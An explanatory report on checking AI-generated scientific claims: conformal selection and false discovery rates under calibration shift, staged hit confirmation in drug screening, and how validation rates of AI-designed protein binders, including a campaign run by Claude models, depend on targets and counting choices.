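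Choi works out how bad this can get. Let p be the share of false claims in the population behind the calibration set, r their share in the new one, and q the target. If false claims score alike in both, then with a large calibration set

FDR is at most r × (the smaller of 1 and q/p)

If 20% of the calibration claims and 80% of the new claims are false, and the target FDR is 10%, the actual FDR can be at most 40%. No tighter limit holds in general, because Choi constructs cases that come arbitrarily close to this one. In a simulation with less extreme scores, the FDR was 30%. When only 2% of the calibration claims were false, the method selected the entire batch, and the FDR was 80%.

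An overseer might calibrate on claims like the 125 that passed the earlier filter, of which 36% were false, and then screen unfiltered claims, of which 90% are false. With a 10% target, the FDR could then be as high as 25%, again assuming that false claims score alike in both populations. The guarantee still holds if false claims are at least as common in the calibration population as in the new one, or if no more than 10% of the new claims are false.

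Dividing by the number of failures plus one, instead of n + 1, removes the dependence on the share of successes but makes the p-values larger. With 72 failures among 199 claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/73, and the shortest possible list from 1,000 claims grows from 50 to 137.

This correction still assumes that old and new false claims have similar scores, which may not be true when the laboratory chose which old claims to test. If it chose them for their high scores, those that turned out false will have higher scores than ordinary false claims. The p-values for new claims will then be too large, and the lists of selected claims will be too short. If chemists chose the old claims for other reasons, the p-values could be too large or too small.

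### What a few fresh random tests buy

Choi measured these effects on AqSolDB, a database of measured solubilities, by trying to pick out highly soluble molecules. Each batch had 2,000 molecules, of which about 20% qualified. The old data had 999 molecules, about 80% of them soluble. In one version, the insoluble molecules in the old data were typical. In the others, Choi favored insoluble molecules that were more oily, and so presumably easier for the model to recognize as insoluble, or less oily and harder to recognize. The target FDR was 10%, and each cell gives the FDR followed by the share of soluble molecules selected.

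| Calibration data | Typical failures | Oily failures | Less oily failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results, dividing by all of them | 39%, 72% | 62%, 94% | 11%, 22% |
| Old results, dividing by failures only | 4%, 8% | 21%, 40% | 0.03%, 0.06% |
| Old failures plus 100 random new tests | 8%, 16% | 18%, 35% | 2%, 4% |
| 100 random new tests alone | 3%, 7% | 3%, 7% | 4%, 9% |
| 500 random new tests alone | 8%, 15% | 7%, 14% | 8%, 16% |

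Only random tests from the new population kept the FDR below 10% in every column. Adding the old failures to 100 new tests doubled the number of soluble molecules found when those failures were typical, but broke the guarantee when they were too easy to recognize. Choi also derives a correction that preserves the guarantee whatever the bias in the old data. The correction is useless, however, because the corrected method never selects a molecule that the new tests alone would have left out.

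An overseer who can't show that old failures resemble new ones should therefore calibrate on randomly chosen new claims. The guarantees don't cover running both versions and keeping the longer list.

### Changing the list without losing the guarantee

Scientists rarely use a computed shortlist unchanged. They may want to retrain the model halfway through, drop near-duplicates or ask for a longer list, and any of these can break the basic guarantee on the error rate. Several extensions keep the guarantee while allowing such changes under restrictions.

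*Re-ranking along the way.* Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, start from another way of describing the basic method. Mix the calibration claims with the new ones, rank them all by score, and discard them one at a time from the bottom. After each step, estimate the share of false claims among the new ones that remain:

estimated share = (number of new claims / (n + 1)) × (1 + failed calibration claims remaining) / (new claims remaining)

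The process stops when the estimate falls to the target. With 1,000 new claims and 199 calibration claims, the first factor is 5, so the process can stop with 50 new claims left if no failed calibration claims remain, or with 200 left if three do.

In the adaptive version, the analyst may use the results of discarded calibration claims to retrain the model and re-rank the remaining claims. If the laboratory tests some of the discarded new claims, the analyst can use those results too. The analyst must not know which of the remaining claims are failed calibration claims and which are new, so software should keep that information hidden. Gui and colleagues found that retraining increased the number of true selections, especially when tested claims were scarce. The method doesn't yet handle new claims that arrive one by one.

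*Diverse shortlists.* A chemist may not want 50 variants of one molecule. Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversifying conformal selections* that removing the duplicates by hand can raise the share of false claims. Suppose a list of 50 has five false claims, and 25 of the true ones belong to a single chemical family. If the chemist keeps only one member of that family, 26 claims remain, and the share that are false rises from 10% to 19%.

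Their method uses e-values to work out how far the list can be pruned without losing the guarantee. In the running example, suppose 80 new claims outscore every failed calibration claim. If the method sets its cutoff there, the overseer may choose any 50 of the 80, such as the most varied 50, but may not cut the list to 20. The rule for setting the cutoff has to be fixed in advance, because trying many cutoffs and keeping the most diverse list could break the guarantee. For some measures of diversity, exact calculation is impractical, and the faster version guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1.3 times the target, though in the experiments it stayed below the target itself.

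*Choosing the error level afterwards.* A laboratory with 60 free slots may care more about filling them than about meeting a 10% error target it set in advance. The basic method's guarantee doesn't cover running it at several targets and picking the most convenient list. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) produces lists of different lengths, each with an estimate of its share of false claims, and lets the user choose one after seeing them all. It guarantees that the true share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average.

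Even with this guarantee, the average share of false selections can exceed the average estimate. Suppose that half the time the estimate is 10% and no claim on the list is false, and half the time the estimate is 50% and every claim is false. The ratios are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the guarantee holds. But the share of false selections averages 50%, while the estimate averages 30%. The estimates are close to an upper limit on the FDR only if they don't vary much from batch to batch.

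### Results on drug-screening data

Jin and Candès tested their method on the same 41,127 compounds, screened against HIV, that were used to compare language models with a random forest. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, used 20% for calibration, and treated the remaining 20%, about 8,200, as new candidates. The results are averages over 100 random splits. The last column is calculated from the roughly 290 active compounds in each set of candidates.

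| FDR target | Compounds selected | Actual FDR | Share of active compounds selected | Active compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 7.9% | about 23 |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% | about 50 |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% | about 118 |

The actual error rate almost matches the target, as it should when the calibration set is a random sample of the same library. But at a 10% target, the method misses 92% of the active compounds. The network was trained only briefly, and a better one would probably find more.

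A strict target is also a poor choice if the laboratory will test the whole list anyway. Raising the target from 20% to 50% adds 176 compounds, of which about 39% are active, compared with 3.5% in the library. A low target makes more sense if each selected compound goes straight into an expensive test, such as an animal study.

Results on smaller datasets are less impressive. Nair and colleagues used 2,874 measured pairs of drugs and G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins on cell surfaces, and counted a pair as good if it bound more strongly than the median for its receptor. They had 503 calibration pairs and 215 new ones. They report results at a target error rate of 50% because ordinary conformal selection chose very few pairs at lower targets. The model's predictions were probably too weak to pick out a group that was 90% good, since the calibration set was large enough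 to allow lists as short as five at a 10% target. The lists selected for diversity were only marginally more diverse than the ordinary ones on one of the two measures they tried.

Gui and colleagues ran a similar test on another family of receptors, with 113 calibration pairs and 225 new ones. Their lists were more diverse than those from the ordinary method. Both methods found nearly all the good pairs in the easier settings, but those settings were very easy. In one, about 80% of pairs counted as good, so selecting every pair would have met even the strictest error-rate target in the test, 25%.

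All of these experiments split an existing dataset at random, which makes the calibration claims and new claims exchangeable. They confirm the mathematics and show how many true claims the method finds, but they can't show how well the guarantee holds when the target or AI model changes.

### Dividing tests between calibration and promising claims

Calibration tests check randomly picked claims instead of the most promising ones. Random tests also find true claims, which partly offsets this loss. In the HIV data, the calibration set contained about 290 active compounds, many more than the method then selected from the new candidates at any of the three targets. Choi's 500 random tests would find about 100 soluble molecules, and the lists based on them added about 60. The tests also serve as a random audit.

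Calibrating on the whole batch works poorly for a single batch of 1,000 claims and a budget of 100 tests. If 49 tests go to random claims, the shortest list the method can return from the remaining 951 has 191 claims. Only about 95 of the 951 are true, so at least half of any such list would be false, and the method will usually return nothing.

Filtering first and then drawing the calibration claims from those that pass works much better. If the laboratory tests 49 of the 125 claims that pass, chosen at random, it confirms about 31, and any list selected from the other 76 must contain at least 16 claims. The overseer gives up only the chance to use those 49 tests on the highest-ranked of the 125, and may get in return a list of claims to rely on without testing. This works only if the scores still separate true claims from false ones within the 125.

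A laboratory that will test every claim before using it has little need for a guaranteed error rate. Calibration is worthwhile when the overseer will act on untested claims or when the next step costs far more than a calibration test, and more so if one calibration set can be used for many batches.

With the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 or a loss of 30, and tests that never err, the laboratory could run 199 tests on claims that passed the filter and confirm about 127, worth 1,270. It could instead test 199 random claims, confirm about 20, worth 200, and use the results to select 50 untested claims from each batch of 1,000. If five of the 50 are false on average, each selection is worth 300. Using the tests for calibration is therefore better than direct testing once there are at least four batches.

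Reusing the calibration set has two risks. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so if the failures in one set happen to score unusually low, every list based on it will be too long. The AI system may also change between batches. Testing a few random claims from each new batch and dropping the oldest calibration results would reduce both risks, but some promising claims would go untested.

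The laboratory can't avoid that cost by reusing its other results. *Maximizing gain in high-throughput screening using conformal prediction* describes screening in rounds, where results from a small part of a library guide the choice of what to screen next. Tests of top-ranked claims are useful for retraining the model in this way, but the overseer shouldn't calibrate on them in the next round as if they were a random sample, because they were chosen for their high rank.

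## How laboratories confirm a hit in stages

The accuracy of a calibration set depends on the test that labels its claims, and a single laboratory test is often wrong. Drug companies know this problem from high-throughput screening, in which robots test a whole chemical library within days. Each compound represents the same kind of claim, such as "this molecule blocks that enzyme". A compound that passes the first assay, or laboratory test, is called a hit. Many hits are false, so the laboratory runs slower and more varied tests on them. Compounds that also pass these tests are called confirmed hits.

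### What each stage removes

*The Discovery of New Inhibitors of Insulin-Regulated Aminopeptidase by a High-Throughput Screening* (Gising, Honarnejad and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical project. The team screened about 400,000 compounds for ones that block an enzyme in the brain, hoping eventually to find a drug that improves memory. In the primary screen, the enzyme cuts a test molecule and releases a fluorescent fragment, so a well that stays dark may contain an inhibitor. The team measured each compound once, at one concentration, and finished in four days.

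The next stage repeats the same assay on the hits. This removes hits caused by random errors, such as dust in a well, a pipetting slip or a chance fluctuation in the reading. Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence*, a guide for researchers, recommends using a fresh sample of the compound where possible. Old samples can decay or contain impurities. When Gising and colleagues chemically analysed 100 promising compounds late in their project, 18 failed.

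Laboratories then measure the effect at several concentrations, often around ten, to produce a dose-response curve. A real effect normally grows with the dose and levels off, so they discard hits whose activity has no sensible relation to the dose. The curve also shows how potent a compound is, which a single measurement can't.

A counter-screen tests one alternative explanation for a hit. *Discovery of Novel Chemical Series of OXA-48 β-Lactamase Inhibitors by High-Throughput Screening* describes a search for molecules that block an enzyme bacteria use to destroy antibiotics, with a counter-screen for compounds that fluoresce by themselves. The researchers let the enzyme work for an hour without the compound, measured the light, then injected the compound and measured again. It was then too late for the compound to block the reaction, so if it still gave an inhibitor's signal, it was probably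 fluorescent, and the researchers excluded it. But a fluorescent compound can also be a real inhibitor, so a counter-screen rejects some true hits.

An orthogonal assay measures the same property by a different physical method, so it doesn't share the first assay's errors. Gising and colleagues switched to a test molecule that releases a dye, and measured the light the dye absorbed instead of the light the fragment gave off. They also heated each compound with the enzyme to check whether the two bind. A compound that binds usually makes a protein harder to unfold, and one known inhibitor raised the enzyme's melting point from about 65°C to 74°C.

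Tests in cells usually come last. A molecule that blocks a purified enzyme may fail to enter a cell, or may kill it. Some projects start with cells to look for an effect on the whole cell, but they still have to check for toxicity. In *Cytopathic SARS-CoV-2 screening on VERO-E6 cells in a large-scale repurposing effort*, 110 compounds passed the dose-response stage, but only 66 also passed the toxicity check.

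The table shows rough relative costs, based on the internal prices in Ohio State University's *Cost structure* for the 2025 financial year. The well counts are illustrative but close to common practice.

| Stage | Main error it removes | Wells per compound | Price per compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | Most inactive compounds | 1 | $1 |
| Repeat test | Random faults | 3 | $3 |
| Dose-response curve | Activity unrelated to dose, or too weak | 10 | $10 |
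| Counter-screen | One known kind of interference | 3 | $3 |
| Orthogonal assay | Errors peculiar to the first method | 3 | $3 |
| Imaging of cells at ten doses | Effects that don't carry over to cells | 10 | $25 |

Each new assay also has a setup fee, typically $7,500, or $10,000 for cell imaging. For a few hundred hits, the setup fee matters far more than the price per well. Neither includes the cost of buying or making fresh compounds.

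Estimates for whole projects also show that confirming a hit costs far more than screening a compound. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, last updated in 2016, put the cost of finding active compounds for a cancer drug at about $472,500 over 12 months, and of confirming them at $522,000 over 18 months. At those costs, a project that screened 100,000 compounds and followed up 580 hits would spend about $5 to screen each compound and $900 to confirm each hit. The authors based these estimates on their own experience and warn that costs vary with the target, so only the rough ratio is worth remembering.

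### Checking the assay before the compounds

Before screening a library, the laboratory has to know that its assay can tell a blocked enzyme from a working one. It fills some wells so as to produce the highest signal and others to produce the lowest, then compares the two groups. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced what is now the standard measure for this, the Z′-factor (pronounced "Z prime"):

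Z′ = 1 − 3 × (standard deviation of high wells + standard deviation of low wells) / (average of high wells − average of low wells)

Suppose the high wells average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 50, and the low wells average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between the averages is 900 and three times the sum of the standard deviations is 180, so Z′ is 1 − 180/900, or 0.8. A margin of three standard deviations around each average takes up a fifth of the gap and leaves four fifths clear. If both standard deviations were 2.5 times as large, Z′ would be 0.5.

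Laboratories disagree slightly about the minimum acceptable score. The Assay Guidance Manual accepts 0.4 or more. The ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility at Harvard treats 0.5 as the absolute minimum and adds that real screens rarely score as well as pilot runs. Gising and colleagues retested every plate that scored below 0.6. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, calls the scoring formula arbitrary but useful.

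A high Z′ shows that the assay is precise, but it doesn't measure how many library compounds will give false results, because the control wells contain none of those compounds. *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* describes a search for compounds that restore a faulty hormone receptor. The repeat test had an average Z′ of 0.8, yet only 35% of the 4,809 compounds retested were active again.

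Laboratories can check for this weakness in advance by testing the assay with compounds known to cause interference. Gising and colleagues used a set that included such compounds. The assay flagged 15 compounds as inhibitors, of which seven were known to interfere with assays and eight had no such record, so the researchers judged the risk to be low. The check covers only the kinds of interference represented in the set.

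### Why a repeat test is not a confirmation

False hits come from two kinds of error. A random error affects one measurement and will probably not recur in a second. A systematic error comes from the compound or the method, so the compound looks like an inhibitor each time the test is repeated. For example, some compounds glow or absorb light at the wavelength the detector reads. Others react chemically with almost any protein. Many clump together into particles that trap the enzyme, which is called aggregation.

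Suppose a laboratory screens 100,000 compounds, 100 of which are active. The assay passes 80% of the active compounds and 0.5% of the inactive ones, which gives 80 true hits and about 500 false ones. The hit rate is about 0.6%, within the 0.1% to 4% range that *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia* gives for primary screens. Suppose also that half the false hits are random and half are systematic, and that an orthogonal assay passes 90% of true hits and 5% of false ones.

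| Tests so far | True hits left | False hits left | Share of hits that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Primary screen and one repeat | 64 | 251 | 20% |
| Primary screen and two repeats | 51 | 250 | 17% |
| Primary screen, one repeat, orthogonal assay | 58 | 13 | 82% |

The first repeat removes nearly all of the 250 random false hits but none of the systematic ones. The second repeat makes the list worse, because almost all the hits it removes are true. The orthogonal assay removes most of the false hits that remain.

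About 54% of the hits in this example pass the repeat test, which a laboratory could report as a respectable confirmation rate, even though four in five of the hits that pass are false.

The clearest real case is a screen of 70,563 compounds against beta-lactamase, another enzyme that destroys antibiotics. *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) worked out the cause of every hit, whereas most screening teams pursue a few good hits and never learn what the others were. Of 1,274 initial inhibitors, 95% stopped working when the researchers added detergent, which breaks up clumps, so they classified these as aggregators. The remaining 70 consisted of 25 potent inhibitors from the same chemical family as penicillin, 12 reactive compounds that attack many proteins, and 33 that were either further aggregators or irreproducible.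 The researchers found none of the specific, reversible inhibitors they had hoped for.

Compounds that interfere with assays can also test as active repeatedly. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* analyzed 327,532 compounds, each tested in more than 257 assays in PubChem, a public database. The median compound was active in 0.4% of its assays. Among the compounds active in more than 1.8% of their primary assays, 93.1% were also active in confirmatory ones. Some of these compounds may really bind to many proteins, but that would usually make them poor drugs too.

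### How different a second method has to be

Changing the detector removes errors that come from the detector, but not errors from compounds that stop the enzyme in a useless way. For example, a clump of molecules that traps the enzyme will lower the reading whether the laboratory measures fluorescence, colour or mass. Gising and colleagues' two enzyme assays would share that error, so the binding test was a valuable addition, although it also relies on a fluorescent dye.

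*Physiologically relevant orthogonal assays for the discovery of small-molecule modulators of WIP1* describes a case in which two different assays made the same error. The researchers screened a compound library with both assays from the start, one based on mass spectrometry (weighing the reaction's product) and one on fluorescence. They retested 58 compounds that were active in both, and 34 passed both again. They then tested for redox cycling, in which a compound keeps generating chemicals that can damage a protein, and found it in two of the 34, which had each passed both assays twice.

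A new method can also bring errors of its own. Mass spectrometry is attractive as a second method because fluorescent compounds don't interfere with it and it needs fewer ingredients that might go wrong. But in 2025, Lin, Pearson and colleagues reported a previously undescribed way for it to produce false hits, along with a procedure for detecting them, in *Overcoming a false-positive mechanism in RapidFire MRM-based high throughput screening*. This is a reasonable argument for using two or three different methods, as *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* describes, but only if each catches an error that the others would miss.

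### Which test to run first

Suppose a laboratory has decided to run several tests and to drop a hit as soon as it fails one. If each test would give a hit the same result at any point in the sequence, the order doesn't affect which hits survive. It does affect the bill, because an early rejection saves the cost of every later test. For independent tests, the cheapest order starts with the lowest cost per chance of rejection:

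cost of the test / share of hits that it rejects

In the example, the repeat test rejects 46% of the 580 hits, and the orthogonal assay would reject 83% of them. If a repeat costs $2 per hit and an orthogonal assay costs $5, the ratios of cost to fraction rejected are $4.40 and $6.00, so the repeat should go first. That order costs $2,735, and the reverse costs $3,094. If the orthogonal assay cost only $3, its ratio would be $3.60 and it should go first, despite still being more expensive per hit.

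With three or more tests, the rule can give the wrong order if some of them catch the same errors. Suppose the laboratory plans two repeats and one $5 orthogonal assay. Each repeat has a ratio of $4.40 when measured on the original 580 hits, so the rule would put both before the orthogonal assay. But after the first repeat, the second rejects only 14 of 315 hits, which raises its ratio to about $45. Running the orthogonal assay second saves $420. The laboratory should recalculate the rejection rates after each stage, using only the hits that are left. It would then probably notice that 13 of the 14 hits the second repeat rejects are true, and drop that test.

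The rule also doesn't account for whether a test is worth including. A computer filter that threw out 60% of hits at random would cost almost nothing, so it would come first under the rule. A better order can also save very little compared with the fixed costs. At Ohio State's prices, setting up a new orthogonal assay costs $7,500 before the laboratory tests anything, while testing 315 hits instead of 580 in single wells saves $265. After paying the fee, the laboratory may as well test all 580 unless compounds or time are short.

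The time each test takes can also reverse the order. A cheap test that takes two months may be a bad first step if a more expensive one takes two days. Some tests also provide more than a pass or fail result. For example, chemists use a dose-response curve to see which compounds are the most potent, and they may want that information early, whatever the test's ratio.

### How many hits survive in real screens

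Gising and colleagues published their figures for each stage, and the steepest losses after the primary screen came when they changed the method.

| Stage | Compounds tested | Compounds that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | about 400,000 | 3,107 |
| Repeat of the same assay | 3,374 | 1,577 |
| Orthogonal assay (absorbed light) | 1,233 | 281 |
| Dose-response curves in both assays | 382 | 219 |
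| Binding test | 382 | 185 |
| Chemical analysis | 100 | 82 |

The researchers ended with 50 compounds, the best of which halved the enzyme's activity at 0.32 micromolar. The number tested at one stage often differs from the number that passed the previous stage, because the researchers deliberately kept some compounds that had failed and tested only 100 of the later candidates chemically.

To count as a hit, a compound had to score at least four standard deviations below average. If measurement noise followed a bell curve, only about 13 of 400,000 inactive compounds would do that by chance. Yet about 1,800 of the 3,374 compounds retested did not pass. Some of these had been added by a model, and others were probably weak inhibitors that had been lucky the first time, another case of the winner's curse. The rest suggest that large random faults are much more common than a bell curve implies,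 so hits need a repeat test even when the cutoff is very strict.

Other screens had similar losses at the repeat stage, though the numbers are hard to compare. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* tested about 78,500 compounds at four doses, and 198 of its 439 hits passed a retest in the same assay at seven doses. The next table lists the screens side by side. Percentages are of all the hits each team retested, except where the table gives another number.

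| What the screen was looking for | Hits retested | Passed the same kind of assay again | Passed a different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitors of the brain enzyme | 3,374 | 47% | 23% of the 1,233 tested |
| Compounds that restore a hormone receptor | 4,809 | 35% | 17% |
| Compounds that separate two cancer-related proteins | 439 | 45% | counter-screens followed |
| Compounds that act on the enzyme WIP1 | 58 | 64% and 69% | 59% passed both assays |
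| Drugs that protect cells from the COVID-19 virus | 158 | 70% | 42% after the toxicity check |

*Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* (Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest comparison. It covers 17 public screens in which a laboratory had retested more than 200 hits. The share of hits that failed confirmation ranged from 11% to 91% across the screens, with a median of 48%. The paper excluded screens where this share was above 95% or below 5%, so the full range is wider. Some confirmatory tests only added repeats, so the hits they confirmed could still include many systematic errors.

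That helps explain why published estimates of false hits vary so much. *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI* puts the share of initial hits that are artefacts at up to 80% to 95%, far above the median of 48%. Both figures could be right, because a laboratory that only repeats its assay will count fewer false hits than one that looks for the cause of each. A confirmation rate therefore means little unless readers know which test was used, and the same will apply to the validation rates of compounds chosen by AI.

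### Using machine learning to choose which hits to follow up

Laboratories usually follow up their strongest hits first. This works badly when many compounds interfere with the detector, because they can produce more extreme readings than any real inhibitor.

Boldini and colleagues tried to better separate real hits from false ones using only the results of the primary screen. They trained a model to tell hits from inactive compounds by their chemical structure, then measured how strongly each hit conflicted with the pattern the model had learned. A hit is probably a mistake if it looks just like hundreds of inactive compounds, and probably real if several structurally similar compounds are also active. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

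This ranking was better at finding true hits than ranking by strength in 15 of the 17 public screens, with average gains of 13% to 50% depending on the measure. In three larger screens at the drug company Merck KGaA, ranking by strength found true hits more efficiently on two of the three measures. Boldini and colleagues suggest that Merck's data contain less noise, so the strength of a hit is more informative there. A laboratory with a low-noise assay may therefore gain little from the method.

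They also looked back at a search for drugs that act on a protein that carries choline into nerve cells. After 11 rounds of testing, that project ended with six compounds from the original library, five of them from its 2,625 primary hits. The model ranked all five in its top 20, while ranking by strength put the best of them no higher than about 150th and one at around 2,300th. A team that followed the model could have found these five with a small fraction of the work, though this is a single case, which the researchers picked for its unusually thorough follow-up.

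The other 15 compounds in the top 20 were false hits, and a separate program flagged most of them as likely aggregators, which are compounds that form clumps. If a whole family of related compounds forms clumps, all its members will register as hits, and the model may learn that the family is active. The method should therefore catch isolated errors better than errors shared by structurally related compounds. Boldini and colleagues estimate that combining their ranking with older structural filters and other programs for spotting false hits could have removed some of the 15 and raised the share of true hits from 25% to 38%.

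Models that search for new compounds can copy such errors on a larger scale. *Evaluating Scalable Supervised Learning for Synthesize-on-Demand Chemical Libraries* trained a model on one screen and used it to choose compounds from far larger collections. Of 28 compounds that then passed a laboratory test, 17 matched filters for chemicals that often interfere with that type of assay. A match doesn't prove that a compound is an artefact, and the study recommends checking with a different assay. But if the laboratory tests a model's picks with the same assay that produced the training data, a high pass rate could partly reflect errors common to both.

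Later work has mostly extended these ideas. *Machine Learning-Driven Data Valuation for Optimizing High-Throughput Screening Pipelines*, also from 2024, brought in a wider range of methods for scoring how much each result helps or harms a model, including some based on deep learning. The 2025 work on aggregation uses models whose predictions chemists can inspect to see which parts of a molecule make it likely to clump. These tools can improve the order in which a laboratory tests its hits, but none of them replaces the orthogonal assay.

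### What the stages throw away

Every stage also rejects some true hits. In the worked example, the primary screen rejects 20 of the 100 active compounds, the repeat rejects 16 and the orthogonal assay rejects six, which leaves 58.

The repeat looks like poor value on these numbers. If the laboratory sent all 580 hits straight to the orthogonal assay, 72 true and 25 false hits would survive, instead of 58 and 13. At the earlier prices of $2 and $5, skipping the repeat would cost only $165 more in total, and 14 of the 27 extra survivors would be true. The example somewhat understates the repeat's value, because it gives every active compound the same 20% chance of failing each time. In practice, strong inhibitors pass almost every time, and most of the compounds lost in a repeat are weak ones.

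Gising and colleagues guarded against such losses by using lenient criteria at each stage. They advanced all 1,233 compounds that had blocked at least 30% of the enzyme's activity in either run, though only 630 had done so in the repeat. Of these 1,233, 281 passed the orthogonal assay, and the team kept another 105 that had failed it but had shown strong effects earlier. Keeping extra compounds adds little expense if the next test is inexpensive, but much more if it is an animal study.

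As another safeguard, a laboratory can retest some of the compounds it rejected. Choosing them at random works poorly after a primary screen because so few are active. In the example, the roughly 99,420 rejected compounds include 20 active ones, or one in 5,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none. Even if a perfect retest found none, the laboratory could conclude only that it had probably missed fewer than about 300 active compounds. Active compounds are much more common among the 265 hits that fail the repeat test, where 16, or 6%, are truly active.

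Laboratories can also use a model to pick the rejects most likely to be active, with mixed results. Gising and colleagues retested 270 compounds that had failed the primary screen but resembled its hits, and none reached 30% inhibition. The beta-lactamase researchers used docking, a computer simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein, to choose 16 compounds from the same library. They tested these at higher concentrations and found two modest inhibitors. In the choline project, the sixth successful compound had failed the primary screen, and Boldini and colleagues' method ranked it first among roughly 300,000 rejects.

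A model trained on a screen's hits can only suggest compounds that resemble them, so it won't find a kind of active compound that the assay always misses. In Gising and colleagues' primary screen, for example, an inhibitor that glowed strongly by itself would light up the well and look inactive. To find such a compound, a laboratory has to retest some rejects with a different method.

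## How often AI-designed proteins and AI-selected compounds work

Laboratories have tested thousands of AI-generated claims that a designed protein binds its target. An AI system designs a small protein to stick to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell, and a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it binds. Published validation rates range from 0% to 100% depending on the target. They also depend heavily on how people count, so two rates can differ severalfold even if the AI systems are equally good.

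### What makes two rates comparable

"Binding" covers a wide range of strengths. Laboratories report strength as a dissociation constant, roughly the concentration at which the target fills half of the binding sites, so a lower number means tighter binding. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) introduced BindCraft, an open-source design program, and reported success rates of 10% to 100%. According to Tamarind Bio's *Bindcraft*, a software vendor's summary of the results, the successes include three designs for one target, the best of which bound at 5.7 micromolar (5,700 nanomolar). *BoltzGen*, which describes a competing program, gives its main results only for nanomolar binders, so those three designs would probably not have counted as successes there.

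The success rate also depends on whether it includes designs that could not be made. In *Confident and Wrong*, LoPrete and Jeremić (2026) evaluated 104 designs from one program for binding to the metal terbium. Of these, 47 bound and 28 could not be produced in sufficient quantity. The paper excludes those 28 and reports a rate of 62%, but for someone who paid for all 104, the rate is 45%.

A success rate also describes only the designs chosen for testing. Another of LoPrete and Jeremić's panels had 93 designs, picked from about 10,000 candidates, so its success rate depends on the filter as well as the generator. Selective publication has a similar effect. A company that tries 20 targets and reports the best ten will look better than one that reports all 20, and readers can't correct for the unreported results. *BoltzGen* says that some of its data are still confidential at collaborators'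 request.

The success rate per design can differ greatly from the success rate per target. Chai-2, a model for designing antibodies, produced binders in about 16% of its attempts, but it found at least one binder for half of its 52 targets, using at most 20 designs for each. The rate per design also depends on the averaging method. Across BindCraft's 12 targets, 60 of 156 designs bound, or 38%, but the average of the targets' individual rates is 48%. The pooled rate is lower because a third of the designs were for one target, the receptor PD-1, and only a quarter of those bound.

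### Anthropic's protein campaign

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes one of the most completely reported campaigns, Anthropic's from August 2026. Two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed binders for 16 targets. People chose the targets, wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words, paid for the computing and ordered the proteins. Claude selected which part of each target to bind, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. The laboratories made the designs without changing them.

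Claude first discarded candidates that resembled known proteins, duplicated one another or had a troublesome composition. Three structure-prediction models then predicted how each remaining design would sit against its target. The ranking score was mostly ipSAE, which measures a predictor's confidence in the contact between two proteins, with a fifth of the weight on whether the predicted position matched the intended one. Claude ran each predictor once to screen candidates and five times to rank the finalists. It often modified its best candidates to raise their scores.

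| Setup | Designs that bound | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, a 24-hour session for each target | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, a 24-hour session for each of two targets | 4 of 90 | 4.4% |
| Total | 354 of 1,320 | 26.8% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a range of 22% to 35%, leaving out the fourth row. That row is weak evidence about Opus 4.8 in general because it covers only two targets and includes 30 designs that Claude had scored but not selected. The advantage of separate sessions is also hard to interpret, because they had 2.8 times as much compute per target.

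Success depended far more on the target than on the setup. Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets, but 72 of 90 designs bound TREM2, an immune receptor, and none of 90 bound maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. The success rate in individual campaigns ranged from 0% to 90%. Results also varied widely between models, even for the same target. Mythos Preview found 14 binders among 30 designs for latent GDF-8, a regulator of muscle growth, while Opus 4.8 found none in 30. Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, an inflammatory protein. Nearly every combination of model, setup and target ran just once, so it is unknown how much of this variation was due to chance.

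The sixteenth target, a mature form of GDF-8, clumped during testing and gave unreadable results at both laboratories, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded its 120 designs. That seems fair, since the test failed rather than the designs. Counting all 120 as failures would also lower the overall rate only to 24.6%.

**How far the two laboratories agreed.** Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how Claude had ranked them. They agreed on 1,099 (89%) of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Because most designs fail, they would still have agreed on about 62% if each had assigned the same proportions of passes and failures at random. The actual agreement is about 71% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement.

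Shanehsazzadeh settled the disagreements with a rule written after the results came in, but the rule barely affects the total, since Adaptyv's results alone give 336 binders instead of 354. A more important limitation is that both companies mainly used surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules sticking to a sensor. They produced and attached the proteins differently, which guards against some errors, but the two sets of tests were not fully independent.

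The standard for success affects the total much more. Of the 1,320 designs, 194 (15%) bound more tightly than 100 nanomolar, 90 (7%) more tightly than 10, and 42 (3%) more tightly than 1. Some of these figures overstate how well the designs bind, because five of the targets consist of several linked units that can bind more than one copy of a design at once.

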